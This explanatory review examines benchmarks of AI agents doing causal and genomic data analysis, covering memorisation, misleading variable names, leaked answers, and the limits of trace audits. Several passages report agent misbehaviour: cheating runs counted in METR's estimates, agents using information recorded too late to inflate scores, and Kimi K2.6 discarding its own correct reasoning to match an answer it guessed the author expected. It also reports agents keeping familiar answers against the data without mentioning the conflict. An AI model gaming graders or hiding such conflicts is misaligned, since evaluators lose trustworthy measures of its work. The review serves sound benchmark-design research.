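GPT-4o and Gemini gave the answer that the name suggested every time. Claude's answers did not depend on the name, but they don't seem to have depended on the data either. All three models got two of the four cases right, the score expected from tossing a coin. GPT-4o and Gemini would have received full marks on a benchmark that used only the two cases in which the name fits the effect.

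This was a small demonstration with three models that are now obsolete. Whether a model can run code also matters, because a model that has to read hundreds of rows as text can hardly calculate an adjusted effect and may have little except the name to base its answer on. Du and colleagues measured how much code helps across their whole benchmark, CausalPitfalls, but not for the drink test. The benchmark has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets about traps such as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within every subgroup. Ten models answered from the raw data, and then again after writing code and seeing its output.

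Using code raised GPT-4.1's average score from 25% to 37%, and its score on questions about confounding and selection from 17% to 47%. The best model, o4-mini, improved only from 41% to 43%. Mistral-7B's score fell from 14% to 8%, and Du and colleagues link such drops to code that failed to run. The scoring rubric also rewards steps such as stating assumptions and reporting uncertainty, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong conclusion.

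Current agents all run code, but they can still trust a familiar name over the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of gene activity in single cells. They then edited the data so that a different option became correct, for example by swapping the values of two genes, and ran the same agents again. The agents based on Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the original questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. After the edits, they chose the new correct answer in only 61% of runs.

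For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the question.

| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the data when it pointed to a new answer | 58% | 93% |

Without the names, accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the agents didn't need them to do the analysis. The GPT agents showed the same pattern. Apparently the agents could read the reversed data all along but often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

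Preferring background knowledge is sometimes reasonable. A biologist who found a well-known muscle gene active in the lining of blood vessels would suspect a mislabelled file. But the biologist would mention the conflict, and in most of the runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never did.

The simplest way to keep an agent from scoring from names is to make them uninformative. *GeneBench-Pro* uses invented genes such as DRX1, which a model can't know anything about. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a set of causal questions in which some variables have made-up names such as "zory" and "qixy". Other questions go against common sense, with "ear shape" as the outcome or "playing card games" as the treatment. Misleading names are the harsher test, because an agent that relies on them will get the answer wrong instead of having to guess. A benchmark's author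 can also keep the data fixed and swap one set of names for another, as Du and colleagues did with the drink. This reveals reliance on names even when the agent is wrong both times.

Removing the names can also make a problem unfair. If age and urinary protein in the salt example were called "zory" and "qixy", an agent could not know which one to adjust for. The author would have to describe the causal order in the prompt, and the problem would no longer test whether the agent could work out that order from subject knowledge.

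Leban and colleagues describe the causal structure in a story. Some of their stories use cause-and-effect pairs from CauseNet, a collection of real-world causal claims, and a model might recognise these pairs. To check whether this matters, they changed only the story and the variable names. They report that the results were stable.

This is reassuring about the pairs they used, but the test is easier than the one with the drink. Their pipeline checks that variable names make sense for the causal graph, so a swap normally replaces one sensible story with another. An agent that trusts plausible names would do equally well on both. Stable scores under misleading names would be stronger evidence that agents work from the stated structure and the data.

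### Memory

Researchers have tested causal discovery algorithms on the same few networks for decades. One of them, Asia, models lung disease with eight variables, including smoking, bronchitis and a recent visit to Asia. Language models do very well on these networks, often without seeing any data. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the networks.

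Researchers tested this by hiding parts of a network and asking models such as GPT-4 to fill them in. In one test, the model received the network's name and had to list its variables, sometimes with a few already given. In another, it received the name and all the variables and had to supply the arrows. In a third, it saw a random part of the network, including the arrows within that part, and had to complete the rest.

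The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the true items that it found. Asia has eight arrows, so a model that lists eight and gets six right scores 0.75. A model that lists only four, all correct, scores 0.67.

| Network | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and all variables | Remaining arrows, from the name and a quarter of the network |
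|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Swedish bus delays (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A perfect score in the middle column doesn't prove that a model memorized the network, because it could know that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen Asia. The other two columns are stronger evidence. Medical knowledge wouldn't tell a model which variables a network called "Cancer" includes, or let a model that had seen two of Asia's eight variables reproduce all the remaining arrows without a mistake. Memory explains scores on the larger networks less fully, because the model could list Alarm's variables perfectly but knew only some of its arrows, and it remembered little of Insurance.

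The scores also depend on how the question is asked. Given only the name of the Asia network, the model scored 0.75 when asked to list its variables, but only 0.25 on the variables when asked for both variables and arrows. A model may therefore have memorised the network even if it scores low on one of these tests.

The two new networks in the table come from papers published after the models' training data ended. Despite the zeros there, a language model can get part of the Alzheimer's network right. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method that asks a language model about causes step by step, and it reached an F1 of 0.54 on that network, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Memory probably explains some of this gap, but the Alzheimer's network may also be harder, because it has 19 arrows and the five experts who built it disagreed about many of them.

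Simulating new data is a good defence against this kind of recall. No text written before the simulation contains the carrier-screening answer of 0.00277, because that number depends on the simulation's random draws. The defence works only while a problem stays private, so it no longer covers GeneBench-Pro's ten public problems.

Even when a dataset is new, a model may recognise the type of problem and the answer that usually goes with it. In one of Leban and colleagues' problems, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to say which variables it must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or declare that the effect isn't identifiable.

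The subsidy is an instrument, like the randomly assigned letters about voting. Without further assumptions, it can show the effect on farmers whose decision it changed but not the average effect over all farmers, so the correct answer is that the average effect isn't identifiable. Seven of the twelve models wrongly treated it as identifiable in all three runs. One of them, Kimi K2.6, distinguished the two effects in its reasoning but then disregarded the difference, on the grounds that the question "likely comes from a course or dataset" whose author expected the other answer.

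In that case, the model went wrong by following a familiar template. When a problem does fit the template, the same habit lets the model pass. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) quotes a critique of a coding benchmark in which two tasks relied on classic programming mistakes with well-known fixes. Two simple baselines scored between 0.875 and 1 on those tasks.

The line between skill and shortcut is hard to draw when an agent recognizes a problem. A statistician who sees that only some patients came to the clinic also remembers a standard remedy, and this is legitimate. Recognition becomes a shortcut when the agent applies the remedy without checking that the problem calls for it. An author could test for this with pairs of problems that look alike but need different treatment. For example, an agent that always reweights would fail a version of the cholesterol problem in which the weights depended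 on a collider. It would still pass a version with the same low attendance in which people stayed away at random, because the weighted and unweighted analyses would both be correct, though the weighted one would be a little noisier.

### Leaked answers and faulty keys

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes memorised training data from leakage in the evaluation itself, which gives a system information during the task that it wouldn't have if the task were new. With simulated data, the most obvious source of leakage is the simulator's output. The simulator for the cholesterol problem has to calculate everyone's untreated LDL before it can subtract the effect of statins. If the author forgot to delete the untreated LDL column, an agent could use it and skip the problem's main difficulty. A copy of the grading script in the agent's container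 would be worse, since it contains the answer key.

Other leaks are less visible. A compressed file can carry its original name in its header, and one agent in Zhang and Li's trials discovered from such a name that two genes had been swapped. Files of single-cell data can also include summary statistics calculated before an edit, which would still show the old values. Zhang and Li now pass every file through the same program, which removes the summaries and writes standard headers. They include the unedited files because an agent could otherwise recognise an edited file by how clean it was.

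Explanatory notes can also reveal the answer. Another critique in *Aligning Autoresearch* concerns a task in which an agent had to notice that a table omitted two requested models. The supposedly neutral evidence file contained a note that they were missing. The benchmark's designers had predicted that baselines would score below 0.6, but the baselines got the maximum score.

Before releasing a problem, an author can search for leaks automatically. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a program that searches all the files an agent can see, and the record of its run, for suspicious phrases. On seven tasks it raised 348 alarms, and a human reader found that none was a real leak. Many occurred because agents had called their own test cases "ground truth". The designers deliberately made the program oversensitive, which is sensible if somebody has time to check the alarms. However, a search for phrases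 wouldn't detect an unlabelled column of correct values.

Li and Ho audited traces by reading the records of GeneBench-Pro trial runs, which gives a better chance of catching a shortcut. A reader might suspect one if an agent opened a file it had no reason to open, solved a ten-step problem in two steps, or reported a number its code never calculated. Agents can't look up the published solutions because they have no internet access.

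An agent can also exploit a leak without looking for one. *LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build models to predict clinical outcomes. Hospital records often contain information that doctors wouldn't have had at the time of the prediction. If the task is to predict on admission who will die, a diagnosis made on the fifth day shouldn't be used, but it will make the predictions look much better. An agent that added whichever variable most improved its accuracy picked variables that were recorded too late to use. So did all four language models tested, even when the prompt didn't emphasize accuracy. The agents that failed the benchmark's audit had the highest apparent scores.

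The urinary protein example has the same problem. A grader that scores only how well an agent predicts the outcome will reward the regression that includes protein, unless the author has removed variables that come after the outcome. If the grader instead checks the estimate against the true effect of salt, it will reject that regression, however well it fits.

Whether cheating runs count as passes or failures can greatly change a score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though it didn't consider either figure robust.

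Cheating can inflate a pass rate by a large factor only if the honest rate is very low. An agent that solves 30% of problems honestly and cheats on another 10% would score 40%. That error is still serious, because it can easily exceed the difference between two competing models' scores.

Reading traces can also reveal faults that make scores too low. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business data analysis, calculates its answer keys from a hidden simulated state, as synthetic benchmarks usually do. In one task, agents had to list the accounts that a delivery platform should remove. The key contained 249 couriers, but the platform had already deactivated 138 of them. An agent that sensibly listed only the 111 active couriers would have found less than half of the key. The designers noticed this while reading traces, corrected the key and regraded every run. In another set of tasks, the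 prompt described three kinds of error as equally serious, but the grader weighted them differently. Full knowledge of the simulated world didn't prevent these mistakes because both were in the specification.

### What a trace audit can miss

Zhang and Li checked all 2,944 of their runs and saw no sign that an agent had left its workspace, used the internet or found the benchmark's answers. But many of the correct answers don't seem to have come from the data.

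In one question, the agent had to name the gene that researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The correct option was PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data and ran the agents again. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left". This broke no rule, and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

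With the original data, the same agent's trace looked like a careful analysis, and an auditor who read only that trace would have had no reason to doubt it. Zhang and Li prove more generally that any trace could come, word for word, from an agent that would change its answer if the data changed or from one that would not. An auditor can therefore use a trace to confirm that an agent ran the right regression, but not that it would have accepted a different result.

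They therefore credit a correct answer only if the agent also passes two tests. When they remove the relevant evidence, the agent must change its answer or say that the data can't support one. When they reverse the evidence, it must give the new answer. By this measure, the Claude agents' score on the 18 questions falls from 95% to 41%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three on the original questions, scores highest, at 56%. However, it often changes its answer after a deletion without saying that evidence is missing.

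The 41% probably exaggerates the problem for benchmarks like GeneBench-Pro. BAISBench questions have a short list of options, and an agent can legitimately rule out three and choose the fourth. The questions also had no option for saying that the data were insufficient, and adding one cut the credit that agents received after a deletion by more than half. Zhang and Li chose the 18 questions because a simple statistic could settle them. Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions met this condition, and the data didn't support the official answer in four of those.

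Having an AI model read the traces introduces other weaknesses. Zhang and Li gave an AI judge a shortened trace of each run and the original answer key. When the data had been reversed, the judge preferred a run that followed the new data over one that kept the old answer only 12% of the time. The figure rose to 83% after they told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough. The judge could evidently recognise an answer that followed the data, but it had been grading runs on whether they agreed with the key.

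The quality of an audit also depends on how well the agent's work is recorded. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted errors into claims made by three AI research systems, then asked AI auditors to find them. The auditors did better on traces from DiscoveryAgent, which keeps a structured record of where each result came from, than on traces from the other two systems. The gap was larger for weaker auditors. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the comparison, but it is plausible that mistakes are harder to find in a disorganised trace.

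Li and Ho's audits of GeneBench-Pro are also limited because they covered trial runs by particular models. A later model may find a shortcut that none of the trial models found. To catch this, the audits would have to continue after release, and readers of a published score usually see neither the traces nor the results of any such audit.

Running an agent on altered data avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on interpreting the trace. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes a light version for everyday use, which perturbs a dataset in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. In a simulated problem, the designer can also work out exactly how the answer should change. For example, if a file codes a person's copies of a genetic variant as 0, 1 or 2, reversing the coding should change the sign of the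 estimated effect per copy but not its size.

Zhang and Li made edits of this kind to four of GeneBench-Pro's ten public problems and ran each Claude model three times per problem. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its 12 runs on the original data and 25% on the reversed data, graded against the new answers. None of the three models passed with the old answer after the edits removed the evidence for it. The agents' answers changed correctly about as often as two runs on the same data agreed.

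This is the best available evidence that agents pass GeneBench-Pro problems by using the data and not from memory or names, but it is limited. The four problems produced only seven passes on the original data, five by Opus 5.5 and two by Sonnet 5. The other six public problems had no edit with an exactly known effect on the answer, and the public can't run the same test on the rest of the benchmark.

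## Can new exams be generated automatically?

OpenAI keeps most of GeneBench-Pro private because a problem stops being a useful test once models can train on the answer. If a program could write new problems on demand, secrecy would matter less. Anyone who suspected that a model had seen the old exam could generate another with a new causal model, data and story.

CausalDS, the benchmark by Leban and colleagues, is a generator with no fixed set of problems. By contrast, an author wrote the equations for each of Li and Ho's 129 problems by hand and revised the problem over several rounds of trials. Leban and colleagues released CausalDS in July 2026 and revised it in October, and the results below come from the revised version.

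### How CausalDS builds a problem

The program first builds a causal graph from one of a dozen small patterns, or motifs, such as a chain, a confounder or an instrument. Sometimes it adds one or two more fragments, each joined at a shared variable. For example, it could take the salt model's graph of age, salt and blood pressure and attach a chain from blood pressure to kidney damage to dialysis.

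At this stage the variables are only letters. A language model chooses a subject and names the variables, usually starting from two real-world concepts in the CauseNet collection. An audit then checks every arrow and every missing arrow in the graph. If the model has named two unlinked variables "rainfall" and "flooding", readers will assume a link, so the model has to try again. Naming is the hardest step to automate. Of the first 895 attempts, 146 failed at naming and only five failed later, when the model wrote the story.

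The story must mention every variable and every arrow, with the right direction, or it fails a second audit and is sent back. In the first batch, the same language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote and audited the stories, so it could have overlooked its own ambiguities. Leban and colleagues therefore used the exam as a check, asking twelve agents to reconstruct the graph from the story alone in 17 tasks with three runs each. The agents got 606 of 612 attempts exactly right, and three of the six misses were refusals by one model. The stories are evidently clear, but agents therefore need little effort to find the causal structure.

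Next, the program gives each variable an equation, such as a straight line, a curve that levels off, a logic gate or a small neural network. It finds the true effect by simulating the finished model with the treatment set to different values, and grades agents against that effect. Li and Ho instead grade against the reference analysis's estimate, so that an unlucky sample can't make a correct analysis fail. In CausalDS an unlucky sample does count against the agent, but only slightly for a point estimate, because the loss grows with the size of the error and there is no cutoff for passing.

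In many problems the program then replaces some variables with noisy measurements. Instead of a column for salt intake, the agent might get four columns, each a different distorted function of salt intake plus noise. A few calibration rows also contain the true values. The agent has to learn from these rows how the measurements relate to salt intake and apply this to the rest of the table, much as an analyst of the cholesterol problem uses the 100 audited patients. Calibration rows make up 15% of the table at the mildest level and 4% at the most severe, where up to six variables are hidden this way.

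The program selects the calibration rows to cover each variable's whole range, including unusual combinations. This shrinks the correlations between the hidden variables to between a quarter and a third of their normal size. If the outcome is one of the hidden variables, an agent that estimates the effect directly from the calibration rows will get an answer too close to zero.

Finally, an algorithm uses the graph to determine whether the quantity in the question is identifiable. The noisy measurements don't change the result, because they make the effect harder to estimate but don't add or remove confounders.

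### When the right answer is to abstain

In the earlier irrigation problem, soil permeability is unmeasured and affects both irrigation and erosion. It confounds any direct comparison of irrigated and dry fields, but an analyst can use the irrigation subsidy to avoid part of this confounding.

In a made-up example, 40 of every 100 farmers irrigate only if offered the subsidy, 30 always irrigate and 30 never do. If farmers offered the subsidy lose an average of 2 tonnes more soil per hectare than those who aren't, irrigation must add an average of 2/0.4 = 5 tonnes on the fields of the 40 whose decision depends on the subsidy. But the data never include the other 60 farmers both with and without irrigation. If irrigation has no effect on their soil loss, the average effect across all farmers is 0.4 × 5 = 2 tonnes. If it adds 10 tonnes on their fields, the average is 8. Both cases fit the same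 data, so an agent asked for the average effect should abstain.

When the quantity isn't identifiable or the agent declines to answer, the grader replaces the task's usual grade with one for whether the agent was right to answer or abstain. An agent fails if it answers an unanswerable question or abstains on an answerable one. The irrigation problem asks which variables the agent must not adjust for, but the grader ignores the contents of any list the agent gives, because no choice of control variables would give the average effect.

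Whether the average effect is identifiable depends on what an analyst may assume. If irrigation had the same effect on every field, the 5 tonnes would apply to all farmers and the average would be identifiable. Some analysts who use instruments assume this. CausalDS judges identifiability from the graph, which doesn't include that assumption. Failing an agent that assumes equal effects is fair only if the task rules the assumption out. Otherwise, the grade reflects the task author's preference.

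Real studies provide few unanswerable problems, because researchers seldom publish questions that their data couldn't answer. In the collections of studies that Leban and colleagues used as a guide, 99.6% of the cases were identifiable, so they set the share of unanswerable problems by hand.

### The overall score

Each exam gives an agent one score, and lower is better. It is the average of three losses, weighted by the number of tasks behind each:

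```
score = [ B × (1 − P) + S × F + N × E ] / (B + S + N)
```

P is the pass rate on the B pass-or-fail tasks, which include all the decisions about abstaining. F is the median loss on the S tasks that ask for a set, such as a list of arrows. E is the loss on the N numerical answers. It combines the median error of the point estimates with the average penalty on intervals.

The grader severely penalizes intervals that miss the true effect. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. The grader divides this sum by 1 plus the size of the true effect, as it does with the error of a point estimate, and caps the result at 10. If the true effect is 1, an estimate of 1.1 gets a penalty of 0.05 and an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 gets 0.2. An interval from 1.1 to 1.3, which misses by 0.1, gets 2.1.

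These penalties make up most of the score. On the harder of the two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 90.4% of 97 pass-or-fail tasks, averaged a loss of 1.475 on 93 numerical tasks, and lost almost nothing on the other ten. Its score was therefore (97 × 0.096 + 93 × 1.475)/200 = 0.7325, and 94% of that came from the numerical tasks.

An agent can therefore score better by abstaining, even when abstaining is wrong. The penalty is 1 for a wrong abstention but can be 10 for a bad interval. Under the formula, an agent that abstained on all 200 tasks of the hard exam would pass the 56 unanswerable ones, fail the other 144 and score 0.72, slightly better than Astra. Its pass rate would be 28%, so readers need to see the pass rate next to the overall score to detect this strategy.

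### What agents scored

Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times on each of two exams. They call the 100-task exam "realistic" because its mix of causal structures and questions draws on collections of real studies. The name overstates how realistic the mix of questions is, since those studies got only 15% of the weight in setting how often each question type appears, and an even spread over ten types got the other 85%. The hard exam has 200 tasks, most with heavy measurement noise. The table shows seven of the agents.

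| Agent | Realistic exam: rank | Realistic exam: pass rate | Hard exam: rank | Hard exam: score | Hard exam: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96.1% | 4 | 0.73 | 90.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 | 72.8% | 1 | 0.56 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 78.7% | 6 | 0.96 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 73.5% | 3 | 0.64 | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 68.6% | 2 | 0.63 | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 81.4% | 9 | 1.14 | 65.2% |
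| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 81.0% | 11 | 1.42 | 69.0% |

Astra had the best score on the realistic exam, 0.2112. Most of its advantage in pass rate came from abstaining on unanswerable tasks. The exam has 16 of these, so each model made 48 attempts at them over three runs. Astra failed to abstain in two of those attempts, Opus 4.8 in 19, Fable 5.1 in 23 and GLM 5.3 in 26. On the hard exam, Astra abstained on every unanswerable task in every run.

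The pass rates on the realistic exam are based on only about 34 tasks, so each task counts for about 3 percentage points. An agent that would pass 80% of all such tasks could easily score 7 points higher or lower on any one set of 34. Astra's 15-point lead over the next agent is about twice that, but many of the gaps between the other agents are smaller.

Scores on the hard exam also varied between runs. GLM 5.3's ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, Fable's from 0.58 to 0.69 and DeepSeek's from 0.55 to 0.69, so another three runs could put these agents in a different order. GLM also used about a million tokens per task, some 60 times as many as Astra. In each run, GLM abstained on about seven answerable tasks, while Astra almost never did. Abstaining may have helped GLM's score if it would have given bad intervals on those tasks.

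In a smaller test with ten attempts at each of 45 tasks, Astra's passes and failures were almost the same every time. GLM usually passed a task at least once in five attempts, but was much less likely to pass all five.

Claude Fable 5.1's results are hard to compare across the two exams because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the stories. Before assembling the hard exam, Leban and colleagues tried 686 candidate stories on Fable and removed the 67 that it refused. They didn't do this for the realistic exam. If the filter also blocked about a tenth of the realistic exam's stories, roughly ten of its 100 tasks tested the filter and not the agent's analysis. Fable's fifth place on that exam may therefore understate its ability.

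Most agents were too willing to trust an instrument, but several were too cautious with the front-door structure. In the textbook example, an unmeasured trait affects both smoking and cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, which the trait doesn't affect directly. An analyst can then estimate the effect in two stages. If smoking raises tar by 2 units, and each unit of tar raises cancer risk by 3 percentage points among people who smoke equally, smoking raises the risk by 6 points. The average pass rate on the hard exam's 30 tasks of this kind was only 40.8%, largely because agents declared the effect unidentifiable. That figure overstates the problem, because the pass rate includes refusals to give a number but leaves out numerical answers.

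Nearly all the agents gave intervals that were too narrow on average, and about three-quarters of the intervals that missed the truth were centred roughly in the right place. Such an agent can give a doctor a good estimate of a drug's effect but badly mislead them about how certain that estimate is. GPT-5.5's estimates were often poor as well. It had the third-highest pass rate on the realistic exam but ranked eleventh, because some of its estimates and intervals were far off when the measurements were noisiest.

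The program controlled difficulty only partly as its designers intended. More measurement noise made problems harder. On the hard exam, the median numerical error grew five- to fifteen-fold from the mildest noise level to the most severe. But the designers also expected questions about what would have happened under another treatment to be harder than simple predictions, and on the realistic exam they were easier.

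### Declaring what the exam covers

The changes in rank between the two exams raise the question of which problems an exam should contain. With CausalProfiler, a generator by Panayiotou and colleagues, researchers must decide this before generating anything. They define a "Space of Interest", which specifies a class of causal models, a class of questions and a class of data. A researcher might specify linear models with 15 to 20 variables, questions about average effects and 1,000 rows per dataset. The program then draws models at random from that space and calculates the answers.

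CausalProfiler tests statistical methods and doesn't write stories for agents, but its results show that the ranking of methods can depend on the space from which the test models are drawn. Panayiotou and colleagues compared four neural-network methods on 500 random models per space, with five questions about each model. On linear models, DCM had the lowest average error, at 0.153, compared with 0.421 for VACA, which also failed to return an answer 53% of the time. When small neural networks replaced the linear equations, VACA had the lowest error of the four, at 0.009, and DCM had the highest, at 0.028.

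Panayiotou and colleagues also prove a coverage guarantee. If all variables are discrete and the simulated noise is flexible enough, the program has some chance of generating every possible dataset in the space. But that chance can be tiny. Linear models, for example, rarely appear unless the researcher asks for them, so an average score mostly reflects the kinds of model the program draws often. The same applies to an exam from CausalDS, and a score is easier to interpret if the report also gives the mix of problems in the exam.

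### Checking answers against a log

In both of these generators, the answer follows from equations. Questions about business records are often messier, because the right answer depends on how the records came about. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that simulates a company's history one event at a time and keeps a complete log, which the agent never sees.

In the simplest example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on day 3 and begins giving free drinks to staff on day 10. The simulator updates the sales table and writes the memos that announce the changes. An agent asked about paid oat-milk drinks has to notice that the sales table has no milk data for the first two days and that some later drinks were free.

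Language models write the questions and the database queries that produce the reference answers, and they can make mistakes. One question was how many Bronze members a chain of shops had in its loyalty scheme as of 21 August. The first reference query counted the members listed as Bronze in the current table and returned 880. But according to the log, the company had reassigned members on 26 August and overwritten the old values. A separate history table gave the correct count of 826. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake as the first query in all 12 runs. Without the log, the question would have looked like an easy one that Opus always got right.

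The first set of exams has 256 tasks in seven simulated companies. The largest company has about 1,000 operational tables, and the simulation took less than 12 hours to compile and run. With access to the files, Opus 5.5 matched the reference answer in 88.8% of runs. In more than half of its failures, it had the right numbers but laid them out differently, and counting these as correct raises its score to 94%. Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the reference answers are right, but the evidence is weak because Opus also matched the wrong count of Bronze members. Checking answers against the log is a better safeguard, though the log couldn't be used to determine the answer to every task, and the system keeps some answers that it labels unverified.

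SynthCorp's method suits questions about what the records contain better than questions about causes. The programs that simulate events failed to reproduce 12.7% of the relationships between columns or rows specified in their descriptions, for instance by sampling two related columns independently. A count used as a reference answer would still be correct, because the query runs on the generated data, but an effect size taken from the description would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that realistic values matter much less for their purpose than realistic tables and documents.

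### Scale against depth

A generator makes some tests practical that would take too much work to build by hand. A researcher can increase the noise and leave everything else unchanged, include dozens of unanswerable questions, or replace an exam after its answers have leaked. Leban and colleagues have published the grading data for the realistic exam. This would ruin a hand-built benchmark, but with a generator it only means that the next test should use a newly generated exam.

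Drawing new exams prevents an agent from memorising answers, but it can still learn patterns that recur in the generator's problems. In CausalDS, the average effect is never identifiable in a plain instrument problem, and 27 of the 100 scenes in the realistic exam are of that type. An agent that had learned to abstain on average effects whenever it saw an instrument would do well on those questions in every new exam, without understanding why the effect can't be identified. Swapping the story and variable names, as Leban and colleagues did in their test for memorised pairs, wouldn't expose this rule, because the causal structure stays the same.

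Automatic generation also spreads mistakes more widely. A faulty formula that a reviewer found in a GeneBench-Pro simulator affected one problem, but a faulty formula in a generator could affect every problem that uses it. Fixing that formula once would also repair them all.

Hand-built problems are still better at testing whether an agent can work out what its data mean. In CausalDS, the story states which variables cause which, and the calibration rows show that a measurement needs correcting. In the carrier-screening problem, the agent has to discover that some readings only look like a deletion, that the test works less well for one ancestry, and that the tested partners are unrepresentative. An expert put those clues in the files and tried out the mistakes that someone who missed them would make. None of the three generators does this for a whole chain of dependent decisions.

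The two approaches can be combined. An expert could write the cholesterol problem once and let a program simulate new patients for each exam, rerun the reference analysis and produce a new answer key. The program would also have to repeat the checks each time, because column 19 only narrowly fails its test. In some new samples, the test would miss the same damage and the reference analysis would pick the wrong variant.

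## How do current agents score on GeneBench-Pro, and where do they fail?

In June 2026, the best agent passed fewer than a third of its attempts at GeneBench-Pro's hand-built problems. By early October, the highest published score had risen to 37.1%.

Li and Ho score a model by averaging its pass rates on the 129 problems, with equal weight for each problem. A model that passed one problem in all ten attempts, a second in two and a third in none would score (100 + 20 + 0)/3 = 40% on the three. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Pro models made five attempts at each problem instead of the usual ten.

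| Model, at its best setting | Pass rate | 95% interval | Problems never passed | Problems passed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 4.6% | 2.6–7.0 | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 2.7–7.4 | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1–11.6 | 70.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 6.0–12.1 | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1 | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2 | 67.4% | 14.0% |
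| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1 | 45.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9 | 55.8% | 30.2% |

Li and Ho computed the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 129 problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, then drew attempts within each problem in the same way and recalculated the score. They did this 20,000 times and used the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Most of the width comes from the choice of problems. Rerunning Sol on the same 129 problems would rarely change its score by more than about 2 points, but a different set of 129 similar problems could easily change it by 6.

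The intervals for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overlap, but both models attempted the same problems, and luck in individual attempts would rarely produce a 4-point gap. Opus 4.8 was therefore probably better on these problems, though it is less certain that it would also score higher on a new set.

The column of problems never passed is biased against models that had only five attempts at each problem. A model with a 10% chance of passing a problem fails all five attempts 59% of the time, but would fail all ten only 35% of the time. This is probably why Sol Pro has more unsolved problems than Sol despite its higher score.

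### More thinking helps, up to a point

Users can choose how much GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers. Li and Ho report its pass rate at six settings, along with the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) it produced.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,400 | 3.7% |
| low | 5,600 | 14.4% |
| medium | 14,400 | 22.5% |
| high | 19,500 | 24.4% |
| extra high | 25,700 | 26.8% |
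| max | 33,200 | 28.7% |

The first 13,000 extra tokens added almost 19 points, and the next 19,000 added only 6. Extra reasoning did not make up for a weaker model. Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at its highest setting while using a fifth as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of Sol's generation, used 118,200 tokens at maximum effort and still scored only 16.5%.

Pro mode uses more computation on each answer and raises weaker models' scores more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* (2026) calculates that Pro mode added 7.1 points for Luna, 5.2 for the mid-sized Terra and 2.8 for Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether these gains justify the extra computation, because Li and Ho give no token counts for the Pro runs. They say comparable figures were unavailable, while The Decoder suspects OpenAI didn't want to share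 them.

Token counts are also missing for models from other companies, so comparing models at their best settings may give one much more computation than another. GPT-5.5, which had no max setting in these tests, scored 12.0% at extra-high effort. Opus 4.8 scored lower at extra high (10.1%) but higher at max (16.0%). Unlike Sol's score, Opus's was still rising steeply at its highest setting, so more computation might have raised it further.

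### Scores since June

The newest results are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September flagship model. Astra scored 37.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. Sol's score is 3.6 points higher than in June, a larger change than a rerun would usually produce. OpenAI may have revised some problems in between, since it calls the September test "GeneBench Pro v13", a label that Li and Ho don't use. The safest measure of progress is therefore Astra's 4.8-point lead over Sol in the same table.

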